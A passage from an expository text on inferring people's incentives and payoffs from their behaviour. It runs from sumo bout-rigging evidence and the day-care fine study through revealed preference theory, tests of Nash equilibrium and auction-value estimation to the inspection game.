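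To test whether wrestlers on 7–7 were simply trying harder because they had more to gain, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two wrestlers met. Those who had won when they needed an eighth win now lost about 10 percentage points more often than in the surrounding meetings. By the meeting after that, their results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed the win and lost showed no such dip. This pattern suggests that the earlier winners were returning a favour, because extra effort in one bout gives no reason to do badly in the next.

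Other tests also count against effort:

- In three tournaments held when the media were reporting allegations of rigging, the excess wins disappeared. The eighth win was presumably worth as much as ever, but rigging was riskier. Three tournaments is a small sample, though.
- The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for a prize and so had more to lose.
- Some pairs of stables, the training houses wrestlers belong to, seemed to exchange favours. Whichever stable's wrestler needed the win tended to get it. If one stable simply had better technique, its wrestlers should have done well in both situations.
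- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt ones met, the one who needed the win did 26 percentage points better than usual. In bouts involving a supposedly clean wrestler, there was no statistically significant difference.

Duggan and Levitt also considered whether an opponent might let a needier man win out of kindness, but they thought this unlikely when losing cost the opponent roughly 10,000 dollars.

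Some of Duggan and Levitt's predictions failed. They expected wrestlers who met often to find it easier to enforce deals, but the number of recent meetings made no detectable difference. The form of payment is also uncertain. They calculate that wrestlers returned about two-thirds of the excess wins at the next meeting, which seems too little to be the full payment. There were rumours of cash payments, but they had no evidence of them.

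Direct evidence emerged in February 2011, when text messages on wrestlers' phones proved that several had arranged results. Police had confiscated the phones while investigating a betting scandal. The Taipei Times (2011) reported at the time that there was no sign that anyone had bet on the rigged bouts. The ranking system made rigging worthwhile even without betting, the motive an outsider might have guessed first.

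Hori and Iwamoto extended the analysis to 390,000 bouts up to July 2012. They reproduced the original findings for the earlier years, and found that rigging in the top divisions declined considerably after 2000. From May 2011, when the first tournament after the scandal was held, they could not detect it statistically. They found no sign of it in any period among wrestlers in the lower divisions, who have little reason to rig bouts under their model. The wrestlers the authorities punished were, on average, those whose results had looked most suspicious. This is unusually good confirmation of an incentive that researchers first inferred from behaviour alone.

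An analyst who took the payoffs from the official rules would have assumed that every wrestler wanted to win every bout. The losers would then have looked weak or lazy, even though some of them were acting on a payoff that was not in the rules.

### A fine can change the offence

In the day-care study mentioned earlier, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks, they only counted the parents who came late. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child a parent collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late pick-ups doubled only in the centres with the fine. In the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine, and lateness stayed at its new level.

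Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that the fine became a price. Suppose a parent feels guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and that this guilt is as bad as losing 15 shekels. The parent will be late only if the extra time is worth more than 15 shekels. If paying the 10-shekel fine reduces the guilt to the equivalent of 2 shekels, the fine and the guilt together come to 12, and the parent will be late whenever the extra time is worth more than that. The total deterrent has fallen by 3 shekels, although the centre intended the fine to raise it by 10.

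With the same numbers, if guilt stayed at 2 shekels after the centres dropped the fine, lateness should have risen again, because only that guilt remained to deter parents. But lateness did not rise noticeably. Perhaps some of the guilt came back, or few parents valued the extra time at between 2 and 12 shekels.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do about repeated lateness, and may have feared that it would refuse to keep their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. In that case, parents' payoffs stayed the same and only their beliefs changed. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents would still remember what they had learned. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from the counts of late parents, but asking parents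 before the fine what they expected to happen might have helped.

The study covered only ten centres in one city, and parents at the same centre probably influence one another, so there was less independent evidence than the number of families suggests. The fine was also small, and a fine of 100 shekels might well have reduced lateness even if it removed all the parents' guilt. The result is a reason to doubt that a penalty simply adds to people's existing motives, but it does not show that fines in general fail.

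### When a rule selects behaviour

In all these cases, people respond to something they want or believe, but a rule can also change how a group behaves without changing any of its members. *Unconscious Economics*, a forum essay, describes three ways incentives work: people may consciously aim for the reward, they may drift towards whatever was rewarded before without thinking about why, or the rule may determine who stays and who gains influence. In the essay's example, video makers earn money per view, and those whose natural style of title attracts more clicks gain a larger audience even if nobody changes how they write titles.

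Suppose a firm has 100 salespeople, 50 pushy and 50 candid, and none of them ever changes style. Each year it dismisses those who sell least, who turn out to be 10% of the pushy ones and 30% of the candid ones, and replaces them with equal numbers of each type. After one year there are 55 pushy salespeople and 45 candid ones, and after two years 59 and 41. The numbers settle at 75 and 25, where the firm dismisses as many of each type as it hires.

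The firm's rule favours pushiness, but pushy salespeople need not want the reward. Some may not know how the firm decides whom to dismiss. The managers may not want pushy staff, and may think they are only keeping the people who sell most. An observer who treated the whole sales force as one decision maker would infer a strong desire for sales, even if nobody had one.

To tell selection from motive, an analyst can follow individuals instead of averages. If the firm stops dismissing people for low sales, those who were pushy to keep their jobs should soon become less pushy. Those who are pushy by nature will stay that way, so their effect on the average will fade only as they leave and others replace them. People who had become pushy without intending to, because it worked, would probably change gradually. *Unconscious Economics* suggests that selection matters more than conscious motives,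 but it gives examples rather than measurements, so how much each contributes in a given workplace is still an open question.

In Duggan and Levitt's sumo study, wrestlers with five years in the top divisions were about 4 percentage points more likely than newcomers to win when they needed an eighth win. Duggan and Levitt suggest that wrestlers need time to build a reputation as reliable partners in rigging bouts. But wrestlers who rig bouts also avoid demotion more often, so they may make up a larger share of veterans even if no wrestler's habits change over his career.

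### What people's own accounts are worth

The simplest way to learn someone's motive is to ask, and the answer is often good evidence. A salesperson who says he has never thought about sales targets may be telling the truth. His answer helps explain his own conduct, but it doesn't explain why three-quarters of his colleagues are pushy, because he may know nothing about the people who left.

Statements are weaker evidence when the speaker gains by giving a particular answer whether or not it is true. In general, a statement is informative to the extent that people with different motives would have said different things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a group of wrestlers rig bouts, and that when a reporter asks them in public, 99% of the honest ones and 95% of the riggers deny it. A denial lowers the probability that a wrestler is a rigger only from 50% to 49%, since nearly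 everybody denies it. An admission raises the probability to 83%, because riggers are five times as likely to make one.

People misreport their motives for many reasons. A wrestler who admits to rigging may lose his career, and a parent who was late because the fine was cheap may prefer to blame the traffic. Accusers can also have reasons to lie, and sumo officials dismissed the allegations of rigging as inventions by disgraced former wrestlers. But the officials had a sport to protect, so their denials were no more reliable. The accusations became convincing because they matched a pattern in thousands of results, although the accusers may have relied partly on those same results when choosing whom to name. The text messages were better evidence, because the wrestlers wrote them to rig bouts with each other and a false message would have defeated that purpose.

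Sometimes a designer can remove the reason to misreport. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 euros to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, an honest bid of 100 wins the painting for 80. Bidding 90 would not lower the price, and bidding 70 would lose the painting. Bidding 130 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between 100 and 130, and then the bidder would pay more than the painting is worth to them. Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the rivals bid.

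But the rules guarantee this only under certain assumptions. Toulis and Parkes (2014), in *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives*, point out that bidders who collude can agree that all but one will hold back. Researchers usually can't check whether participants are honest, because they see only the reports. Toulis and Parkes studied kidney exchanges, in which hospitals report information to a central programme. To estimate what share of hospitals are honest, they assume that researchers already know how honest and dishonest reports would be distributed. If honest hospitals would report ten patients on average and dishonest ones six, an average of nine suggests that three-quarters are honest. If dishonest hospitals would report eight, the same average suggests that only half are.

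## What choices reveal about preferences

When people's accounts of their motives are unreliable, an observer can ignore them and study only what people choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed doing this for consumers. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more reveals a preference for the first. This approach, known as revealed preference, began as a theory of one person choosing alone, with no rivals to predict.

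### Testing a shopper for consistency

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread, and the prices change from one week to the next.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | 5 | 4 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and had a euro left over for more food. A shopper who prefers more food to less must therefore strictly prefer the week 1 basket. But in week 2 the shopper turned down the week 1 basket even though it was cheaper, which implies a strict preference for the week 2 basket. No fixed set of preferences that ranks more food above less can explain both purchases.

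*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how economists developed this test. Samuelson's version compared only pairs of baskets. In 1950 Houthakker extended it to chains, because someone might choose A over B, B over C and C over A without contradicting themselves on any one pair. Both men assumed that the economist knew what the shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Afriat worked out the test for a finite list of purchases, which is all that economists can observe in practice.

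Economists now use a rule called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It forbids any chain of purchases in which the shopper bought each basket when the next basket in the chain cost the same or less, and bought the last basket when the first cost less. The purchases from the two weeks in the table form the shortest possible chain of this kind.

A shopper with a fixed preference for more over less will obviously obey the axiom. Afriat's theorem adds the surprising converse, that whenever a list of purchases obeys the axiom, there is some utility function that the purchases maximise. Utility is another name for payoff, and here it is a number attached to each basket. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove the theorem by way of a set of inequalities. For each week *t*, the economist looks for a utility *u* and a positive number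 λ, roughly the value of an extra euro, such that for every other week *s*

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket *s* − cost of basket *t*, both at week *t* prices)

Each time, the shopper in the table could have bought the other basket for a euro less, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

Suppose instead that the shopper had swapped the two baskets, buying more of whichever food was cheaper each week. Each basket would have cost 4 euros when the shopper bought it, and the other would have cost 5. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂, which have many solutions. For example, both utilities can be 0 and both λs can be 1. The theorem's recipe then gives a basket of *a* apples and *b* loaves a utility equal to the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4. In week 1 a basket costs a +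 2b euros, so no basket the shopper can buy with 4 euros has a utility above 0. Two apples and a loaf have a utility of 0, so this function explains the purchase. The same reasoning works for week 2.

### What a consistent record shows

The solution just given makes the shopper indifferent between the two baskets. But u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0 also satisfy the inequalities, with both λs still at 1, and so do u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1. The purchases are therefore consistent with preferring the first basket, preferring the second, or being indifferent. They pass the test but don't reveal how the shopper ranks the two baskets, because neither basket was affordable when the shopper bought the other.

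More purchases would narrow the set of utility functions that fit, but never to a single one. For instance, squaring a set of positive utilities leaves every basket in the same order and so predicts the same purchases. Purchases of this kind also cannot show whether each extra apple is worth less to the shopper than the one before. Afriat's theorem implies that if any preference for more over less fits the record, so does a utility function in which each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before.

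Economists have to assume even that shoppers prefer more to less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function fits every list of purchases, since a shopper who finds all baskets equally good might buy any of them.

Passing the test shows that people choose as if they were maximising some utility function, but they may not actually decide that way. A shopper who spends half the money on apples and half on bread every week, purely out of habit, will never violate the axiom, because an even split happens to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. Motives can also differ from what an action suggests. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) uses the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. This person evidently prefers rioting to not rioting, but perhaps only because staying on the sidelines seems dangerous.

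Failing the test is just as open to interpretation. The shopper in the table may have been careless or changed tastes between the two weeks. The record may also come from two shoppers, such as a couple who take turns. If the one who shops in week 1 loves bread and the other loves apples, each can be consistent while their joint record violates the axiom. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that households often fail such tests, which is one reason economists began to model households as several people who bargain with each other.

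### Whether payoffs are records of choice

Binmore applies revealed preference to the prisoner's dilemma, calling the players Adam and Eve. To fill in Adam's payoffs, Binmore first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve would cooperate. If Adam would defect, Binmore gives that outcome the larger number. He then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve would defect. If Adam would defect in both cases and is consistent, he will also defect when he doesn't know what Eve will do.

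On this view, the choices come first and the payoffs only record them. Binmore therefore calls it "nonsense to say that Adam chooses the former because its utility is greater", in a passage that Lehtinen quotes. If Adam cooperates, we have written down the wrong game. Binmore wants to keep psychology out of the theory. He argues that a utility function that fits someone's behaviour shows that the behaviour is consistent, but not why it is.

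In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the idea of revealed preference. He says they reasonably wanted testable theories, but mistakenly concluded that they should avoid mentioning mental states. His main objection is that choice depends on belief as well as preference, as in the example of the shop that cut its price. With suitable beliefs, any choice is compatible with any preference.

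Hausman accepts that choices reveal preferences once we know the chooser's beliefs. He denies that this helps Binmore's side, because this inference treats preference as a state of mind that combines with belief to produce a choice, not as the choice itself. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks Hausman concedes too much. An investor might want high returns, expect a soybean fund to provide them, and buy a different fund by mistake or on impulse. An observer who knew this investor's beliefs would wrongly infer that the investor wanted low returns.

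Lehtinen retells one of Hausman's later examples, which comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses.

| Outcome | Darcy's payoff | Elizabeth's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 2 | 2 |
| Proposal accepted | 3 | 1 |
| Proposal refused | 1 | 3 |

If Darcy thinks Elizabeth will accept with probability *q*, proposing is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) to him, which is more than the 2 he gets from not proposing only if *q* is above a half. If he rightly expects a refusal, he doesn't propose, even though he most wants to marry her. No choice of his could reveal that he prefers acceptance to refusal, because Elizabeth decides between the two.

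Lehtinen adds that observers see only the moves players actually make. In his example, the first player goes left or right. After left, the second player chooses between outcomes A and D, and after right, between B and C. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are A = (2, 4), B = (3, 2), and (0, 3) for both C and D. The second player would choose A after left and C after right, so the first player goes left and the game ends at A. The first player's favourite outcome is B, so an observer who inferred from the move left that the first player prefers A to B would be wrong.

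An observer who sees only this play learns little. The second player evidently prefers A to D. The first player prefers A to whatever would have followed a move to the right, but the observer can't tell whether that was B or C. Four outcomes form six pairs, so the two players' rankings involve twelve comparisons, and the observer has learned only one of them.

Binmore could reply that his questions are about what Adam would choose if he knew Eve's move, not about what Adam does in the game. Lehtinen accepts this reading of payoffs, but objects that it replaces observed choices with hypothetical ones, and so gives no method for finding out what anyone's payoffs are. His objection seems right for an observer who has only a record of play. But an experimenter can turn Binmore's questions into real choices by fixing the other player's move and telling subjects what it is. These choices show the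 subjects' payoffs in the original game only if they value the outcomes the same way in both settings.

Some philosophers have recently defended revealed preference. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that the objection from critics such as Hausman shows only that economists must refer to people's minds when describing the options. In Darcy's case, we would have to say that he was choosing between silence and a proposal he expected to fail. Given that description, his preference can still be just a pattern in his choices.

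Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to a different objection, that a preference which merely summarises choices cannot explain them. She answers that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without identifying a cause. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that none of the recent defences succeeds.

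This dispute matters less for inferring incentives than its participants suggest. Thoma's version still requires the observer to know what Darcy expected Elizabeth to say. His silence does not reveal that expectation, whether we count it as part of the option or as a separate belief.

### An assumption that choices cannot test

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that every inference from choice to preference needs some assumption that we cannot test by observing choices. Their extreme example is a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death. We would naturally infer that she is better off with cake, but she might also care about which options were open to her. She could then prefer cake whenever she has a choice, and prefer death when someone imposes it on her. Her choices could not rule this out, because we only observe them when she has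 a choice.

If we ask her to choose between two sealed fates, one containing only cake and the other only death, both outcomes are available to her again, so her answer shows only what she prefers when she has a choice. Her preference might be different when she has no choice. We dismiss that possibility as absurd, but nothing she has done rules it out.

Köszegi and Rabin conclude that when economists rely on untestable assumptions, they may as well choose reasonable ones, which can include assumptions about mistakes. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. A bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar if the next flip is heads, and a bet on tails gives her a 45% chance if it is tails. If a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she will bet on tails only if she believes the probability of tails is above 55%. Another explanation is that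 she simply enjoys betting that the coin will change sides. Her bets cannot rule this out, but it would be a strange taste, whereas the belief that tails is "due" is a well-known error called the gambler's fallacy.

We can learn more about her preferences if we assume she is making a mistake than if we assume her tastes depend on how the coin lands. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she asks for them on the result she thinks more likely. If instead her tastes depend on how the coin lands, we can't infer anything from her requests about which berries she likes.

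### What joint choices can refute

Since the late 1990s, economists have also asked what a record of play could refute when the players' payoffs are unknown. One play of one game refutes almost nothing, so they assume the observer sees the same players in many related games, each with some of the actions removed.

Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, studied games in which everyone moves at once. He found two conditions that hold exactly when some set of preferences would make the players' choices the Nash equilibria of every game. First, if the players choose an outcome in a game, they must still choose it after some actions are removed, as long as it is still possible, because removing actions cannot give anyone a new reason to deviate. An extra rule covers ties when only one player has a choice. Second, if the players choose an outcome in two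 different games, they must also choose it in the smallest game that contains both.

Suppose two firms both keep their prices high when they are free to set them, but when a regulator fixes either firm's price at the high level, the other firm cuts its own. Both prices could still have stayed high in the regulated game, so the price cut violates the first condition. An observer can therefore reject Nash equilibrium without knowing either firm's profits. The firms may have had an agreement that lapsed when the regulator stepped in.

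The test assumes that removing an action does not change how players value the remaining outcomes. Falk and colleagues found that responders judge an offer partly by what else the proposer could have offered, which suggests that this assumption is sometimes false.

Suppose instead that each firm charges the low price whenever it can. This fits Nash equilibrium, and the firms may well be in a prisoner's dilemma, each wishing that both would charge more. But the record would look the same if both firms liked low prices best and had agreed on them. Sprumont proved that when two players settle on a single outcome in each game, any record that fits Nash equilibrium also fits efficient cooperation. Efficient cooperation means that the players always choose an outcome where no alternative would make one better off without making the other worse off. Some records, however, fit efficient cooperation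 but not Nash equilibrium.

These tests also require a lot of data, since the observer must see every combination of available actions. *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains* (Carvajal, 2004) considers a more realistic case, in which players choose from a continuous range, such as prices, and the observer has only a limited number of observations. The data could still refute Nash equilibrium in principle, but the test is so weak that a researcher should expect them to pass. A stronger test would need further assumptions, such as that each firm always wants to raise its price when its rivals raise theirs.

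Ray and Zhou found similar conditions in 2001 for games in which players take turns. In the small ultimatum game, for example, an observer could watch the full game and three reduced versions, each with one of the three plays removed.

- Without the equal split, the responder simply accepts or rejects the 90/10 offer.
- Without rejection, the proposer chooses between the equal split and an offer that is sure to succeed.
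- Without acceptance, the proposer chooses between the equal split and an offer that is sure to fail.

Each reduced version has two possible results and the full game has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records. Subgame perfection allows only eight, because the results of the three reduced versions determine what should happen in the full game. If the responder accepts in the first version and the proposer makes the 90/10 offer in the second, the proposer should make that offer in the full game too. A proposer who splits equally instead violates subgame perfection, perhaps because they wrongly fear rejection.

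Even a complete record that passes does not identify the game. It never shows where the responder ranks the equal split. It shows whether the proposer would rather have the 90/10 offer accepted or rejected only if the proposer ranks the equal split between those two outcomes. In that case, three of the 36 possible games remain. Otherwise, six remain.

### Detecting pure conflict

Sometimes an observer wants to know only what kind of game the players are in. In a zero-sum game, the players' interests are completely opposed, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* (Lee, 2011) showed how to recognise such games from choices alone.

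Imagine two firms that each adopt one of two technical standards, and suppose that both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a zero-sum game, one number *v* can describe each outcome, with the first firm wanting it high and the second wanting it low. Write *v*(1, 2) for the outcome in which the first firm adopts standard 1 and the second adopts standard 2. Since neither firm wants to leave either matching outcome,

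v(1, 1) ≥ v(2, 1) ≥ v(2, 2) ≥ v(1, 2) ≥ v(1, 1)

The chain ends where it began, so all four numbers must be equal and the mismatched outcomes must be equilibria too. If the firms choose only the matching outcomes, their interests are not completely opposed. Lee proved that zero-sum games impose only one extra condition, which is that whenever two outcomes are equilibria, swapping one player's action between them must give another.

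The test could be useful even in laboratories, where the experimenter knows the money at stake but may not know what the subjects care about. Two subjects who each care only about being ahead of the other are in a zero-sum game, whatever the experimenter pays them. Like Sprumont's test, though, this test requires the observer to see all the equilibria of every version of the game.

### When only the outcomes are visible

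In all these tests, the observer knows the game form, but outsiders often don't. They may see what a company or a government decides without knowing who had a say or in what order. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) showed that such an observer can never refute the assumption that the players use backward induction, working out the last move first, and are never indifferent between options. Whatever is chosen from each set of options, some game with some players would produce exactly those choices.

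Suppose a company is choosing a site for a new office, and an outsider sees these decisions as different sites become available:

| Available sites | Site chosen |
|---|---|
| Lyon, Milan | Lyon |
| Milan, Porto | Milan |
| Lyon, Porto | Porto |
| Lyon, Milan, Porto | Lyon |

No single ranking of the cities can explain the table, because the first three choices form a cycle, but two people with ordinary preferences can produce it. Suppose a director can either pick Lyon or let a deputy choose between Milan and Porto. The director likes Porto best, then Lyon, then Milan, and the deputy prefers Milan to Porto. When Milan is unavailable, the director lets the deputy choose, knowing that the deputy can only pick Porto. When Lyon and Milan are both available, the director picks Lyon, with or without Porto on the list, because the deputy would pick Milan. When only Milan and Porto are available,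 the deputy picks Milan.

Stranger patterns of choice take more decision makers to explain. Suppose the company chose Lyon over Milan, Lyon over Porto and Milan over Porto, but chose Porto when all three were available. A game with five decision makers, in which several routes can lead to the same city, produces these choices.

Bossert and Sprumont prove that such a game always exists. They start from a single ranking of the options and count the sets of options where the actual choice departs from it. They first show how to build a game that handles one exception. If there are more, they take two of them and build two games, each of which gets a different one wrong and everything else right. They then add a new player who moves first and decides which of the two games to play, and they choose this player's preferences to favour the correct result in both cases. Everywhere else the two games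 lead to the same result, so the new player's decision makes no difference. Repeating this step covers any number of exceptions. The proof can keep adding players because the observer doesn't know how many there are.

*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extended the theorem to players who may be indifferent, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extended it to choices with a random element. But even partial knowledge of the game form can make refutation possible again. Bossert and Sprumont cite earlier work by Xu and Zhou, who showed that some records cannot be explained if each option can appear at only one point in the game. If the outsider knew that the company really consisted of a director who could pick Lyon and a deputy who chose between the other two, they could not explain the choice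 of Porto from all three sites, because the deputy would have had to pick Porto over Milan after picking Milan when only those two were available.

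## Working back from one-shot play to payoffs

Economists can recover payoffs most precisely when they know the rules of a game and have seen many people play it. Sealed-bid auctions meet both conditions. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidding the item's full value to you, which is the best strategy in a Vickrey auction, gains you nothing here because you would pay exactly what the item is worth to you if you won. Bidders therefore bid less than their value, and economists have to work out how much less in order to recover that value.

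### From bids to values

*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed how to infer bidders' values from their bids without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of values. It assumes that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, that these values come independently from the same distribution, and that bidders care only about their expected gain in money. It also assumes that bidders play a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among players with private information.

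Let *G(b)* be the share of bids below *b*, and let *g(b)* be the density of bids, which measures how many bids lie close to *b*. Economists can estimate both from past auctions. A bid of *b* beats any one rival with probability *G(b)*. If there are *n* bidders, someone who values the item at *v* therefore has an expected payoff of

(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Raising the bid by a cent makes winning slightly more likely, but it also costs the bidder a cent whenever they would have won anyway. At the best bid, the gain and the cost are equal:

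(v − b) × (n − 1) × G(b)ⁿ⁻² × g(b) = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Solving for *v* gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) × g(b))

Everything on the right is observable. As in other games, assuming equilibrium lets the recorded bids stand in for the bidders' unseen beliefs.

Suppose there are two bidders, and past bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50 euros. Then *G(b)* is b/50 and *g(b)* is 1/50, so the fraction in the formula equals *b* and the value is twice the bid. Someone who bids 30 euros values the item at 60, and values overall are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

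### The same bid from a more cautious bidder

Now suppose that bidders dislike risk, and that the utility of a gain is its square root. A gain of 100 euros is then worth only twice as much as a gain of 25. Such bidders are willing to give up some of their possible gain for a better chance of winning, so they bid closer to their value. With two bidders, they choose *b* to maximise

√(v − b) × G(b)

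and the best bid satisfies v − b = ½ × G(b)/g(b). With the same record of bids, the value is now one and a half times the bid. A bid of 30 implies a value of 45, and values are spread between 0 and 75.

Both explanations produce the same bids, but they imply different revenue if the seller switches to a Vickrey auction. The higher of the two bids now averages about 33 euros. In a Vickrey auction the price would be the lower of the two bidders' values. If the bidders are cautious and their values stop at 75, that price averages 25 euros, so the seller would lose a quarter of the revenue by switching. If they aren't cautious and their values go up to 100, it averages 33 euros and the seller would lose nothing.

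More bids from the same kind of auction would not help. Campo, Guerre and colleagues proved in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders* (2002) that some degree of risk aversion can explain any reasonably smooth distribution of independent bids, even if utility is restricted to a simple power of the gain, such as its square root. A model that allows for risk aversion is therefore almost impossible to refute using bids alone.

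Observed bids can refute the simpler model, in which bidders care only about expected money. Suppose half the bids are spread evenly between 0 and 40 and the other half between 40 and 50, with a short, smooth transition at 40. The formula gives a value of about 80 just below the transition and about 50 just above it. This contradicts the model, since bidders with higher values should bid more. Sufficiently risk-averse bidders could have produced these bids, because risk aversion shrinks the gap between bid and value.

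To separate values from risk aversion, economists need something that changes the bids in a known way. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, use the number of bidders. They assume that the distribution of values is the same however many people take part. In the example, the two explanations agree about auctions with two bidders but not about auctions with three:

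| | Highest value | Highest bid, two bidders | Highest bid, three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders care only about expected money | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| Utility is the square root of the gain | 75 | 50 | 60 |

The comparison would mislead if more desirable items attracted more bidders. Suppose bidders have square-root utility, but values go up to 83 in the auctions with three bidders. The highest bid would then be 67, and an economist who assumed that values were the same in both kinds of auction would conclude that bidders did not mind risk.

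Campo and colleagues use differences between the items instead. They assume that bidders have the same attitude to risk in every auction. They also assume that economists know the general form of the utility function and of how one point of the value distribution, such as its top, varies between items. In the simplest case, two kinds of item have the same highest value but different highest bids. They show that neither assumption about form is enough on its own. Using this method on US Forest Service timber auctions, they found that bidders were fairly averse to risk.

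Economists may also miss features of an item that the bidders can see, such as the quality of a stand of trees. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* shows that economists can still recover risk aversion if they have several bids from each auction and the number of bidders varies. But all these methods depend on assumptions about how bidders respond to each other. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) assumes that bidders are unsure how their rivals will bid, and derives a different way to convert bids to values. Economists can check such estimates using laboratory auctions, in which the experimenter assigns the values.

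### Why a harsher penalty may leave shirking unchanged

In an auction, a higher bid points to a higher value, as most people would expect. In other games the intuitive reading of behaviour is wrong. Suppose a worker can work or shirk, and a manager can inspect or not. Shirking saves the worker 10, but a worker who is caught pays a penalty of 40. An inspection costs the manager 5, and catching a shirker is worth 20. The worker's payoff comes first in each cell:

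| | Manager inspects | Manager doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker works** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Worker shirks** | −30, 15 | 10, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. A manager who expects work won't inspect, but a worker who expects no inspection will shirk. A manager who expects shirking will inspect, and a worker who expects an inspection will work. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where the manager inspects some of the time and the worker shirks some of the time.

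A worker is willing to mix only if working and shirking are equally good. If the manager inspects with probability *p*, shirking saves the worker 10 and costs 40*p* on average, so *p* must be 25%. A manager is willing to mix only if inspecting and not inspecting are equally good. If the worker shirks with probability *s*, an inspection costs the manager 5 and brings in 20*s* on average, so *s* must also be 25%.

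Now the firm doubles the penalty to 80. The worker is indifferent when 80*p* equals 10, so the inspection rate falls to 12.5%. The manager's costs and rewards are the same as before, so the worker still shirks 25% of the time. If the worker shirked less often than that, the manager would do better not to inspect, and without inspections the worker would go back to shirking.

Workers care so much about the penalty that half as many inspections now deter them equally well, but an observer who saw only that shirking was unchanged might conclude that they didn't care about it. An observer who had only the disciplinary records could make the opposite mistake and conclude that shirking had halved, because the manager used to catch a shirker on 6.25% of days and now does so on about 3%.

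In this game, each player's behaviour reflects the other player's payoffs. The inspection rate of 25% implies that shirking saves the worker a quarter of the penalty, and the shirking rate of 25% implies that an inspection costs the manager a quarter of what catching a shirker is worth. To reduce shirking, the firm would have to change the manager's payoffs. If inspections cost 2.5 instead of 5, shirking would fall to 12.5%.

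These conclusions assume that both players are in equilibrium before and after the change. Each must know how often the other inspects or shirks and respond to that rate, and the manager must be free to adjust the inspection rate. If head office instead ordered inspections on a quarter of all days, doubling the penalty would make shirking lose a worker 20 on average and save only 10, and workers who responded to this would stop shirking altogether. Players whose choices are partly random may also respond to their own penalties, even when the manager is free to adjust.

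### The feasible payoff set

We could infer a ratio from the inspection rate because we already knew what kinds of gains and losses the worker faced. If an observer knows only the available actions and how often each player takes them, many more payoffs could explain the play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of all such payoffs, called the feasible payoff set.

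Suppose one player, Row, takes action *i* with frequency *xᵢ*, and the other player, Column, takes action *j* with frequency *yⱼ*. Let *a(i, j)* be Row's payoff when these actions meet. The expected payoff of action *i* is then

U(i) = Σⱼ yⱼ × a(i, j)

Row's payoffs are feasible if no single action would have done better than Row's actual mixture:

Σᵢ xᵢ × U(i) ≥ U(k) for every action k

All the actions Row uses must have the same expected payoff, and any action Row never uses must have an expected payoff no higher than that. Column's payoffs must satisfy the same conditions.

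In the inspection game, let *L* be what the worker loses by shirking when the manager inspects, and *H* what the worker gains by shirking when the manager doesn't. The worker uses both actions, so 0.25*L* must equal 0.75*H*, or *L* = 3*H*. The true values, *L* = 30 and *H* = 10, satisfy this equation, but so do *L* = 3 and *H* = 1.

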